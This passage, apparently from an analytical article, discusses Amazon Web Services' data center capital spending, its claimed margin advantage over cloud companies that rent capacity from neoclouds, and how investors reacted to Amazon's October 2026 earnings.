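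Jassy also compared AWS with cloud companies that get capacity from neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. He said that using neoclouds makes a cloud company's operating margin about 3,500 basis points (35 percentage points) lower than leasing data centers for the long term. If AWS makes $39 in operating profit on every $100 of revenue from its own capacity, it would make only $4 using a neocloud's.

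For that to be true, each $100 of revenue would have to cost $96 to serve instead of $61, or 57% more. A gap of this size is possible because the neocloud needs a profit of its own and usually has to buy Nvidia's expensive chips. But Jassy gave no breakdown, and the advantage may come partly from Trainium rather than from owning or leasing the building. *How Amazon Plays the Long, Expensive Data Center Game That Neoclouds Can't*, Vaughan's account of a visit to an Amazon project in Pennsylvania, partly supports the broader point. It describes large technology companies claiming some of the infrastructure that is hardest to secure.

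Keeping this margin slows AWS's growth. While AWS is turning customers away, capacity from a neocloud would add revenue even at a 4% margin. Amazon might accept that margin if it cared only about making Bedrock as large as EC2, but it also wants the business to be profitable.

### How investors responded

In July, analysts were already concerned about the spending. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked whether Amazon could start to slow its data center spending in 2027. Jassy replied by describing how much capacity customers had already reserved for 2027 and 2028. Colin Sebastian of Baird asked where the money would come from. Olsavsky said Amazon had issued debt that year and had many other options, but had no plans to announce.

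The day before the October results, Bishop wrote in *Amazon earnings preview* (2026) that investors were looking for signals about spending in 2027. Analysts expected total revenue of about $202 billion. Amazon reported $201.9 billion, and AWS did better than expected, but the shares fell after the market closed on 29 October. Herrera put the initial fall at 5%, while Bishop reported more than 7% in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (2026).

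AI spending was only one of the reasons. Amazon's profit, advertising growth and forecast for operating profit in the holiday quarter all fell short of analysts' estimates. Investors were also nervous about the whole industry. Alphabet's shares had fallen sharply earlier that day, after the company reported weaker growth than analysts expected and said it had burned through more cash.

The fall was probably not a reaction to the Bedrock forecast. Investors had known of the comparison with EC2 for a year, and D'Innocenzio reported the fall before the conference call on which Jassy repeated the comparison. Investors had also seen his growth forecasts for AWS in the written results, but those did not prevent the fall. *Amazon's cloud acceleration lifts profitability as AI spending absorbs cash* (Hsiao, 2026) summed up the results as stronger cloud profits alongside a growing need for cash.

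On the call, Jassy said Amazon could afford its plans and would keep investing, but he gave no figure for 2027. If cash from operations grows by another 29% over the next year, it will reach about $217 billion. Capital expenditure of $250 billion would make free cash flow about −$33 billion, and $300 billion would make it about −$83 billion. Amazon would have to cover the shortfall from savings, by borrowing, or by selling assets or shares.
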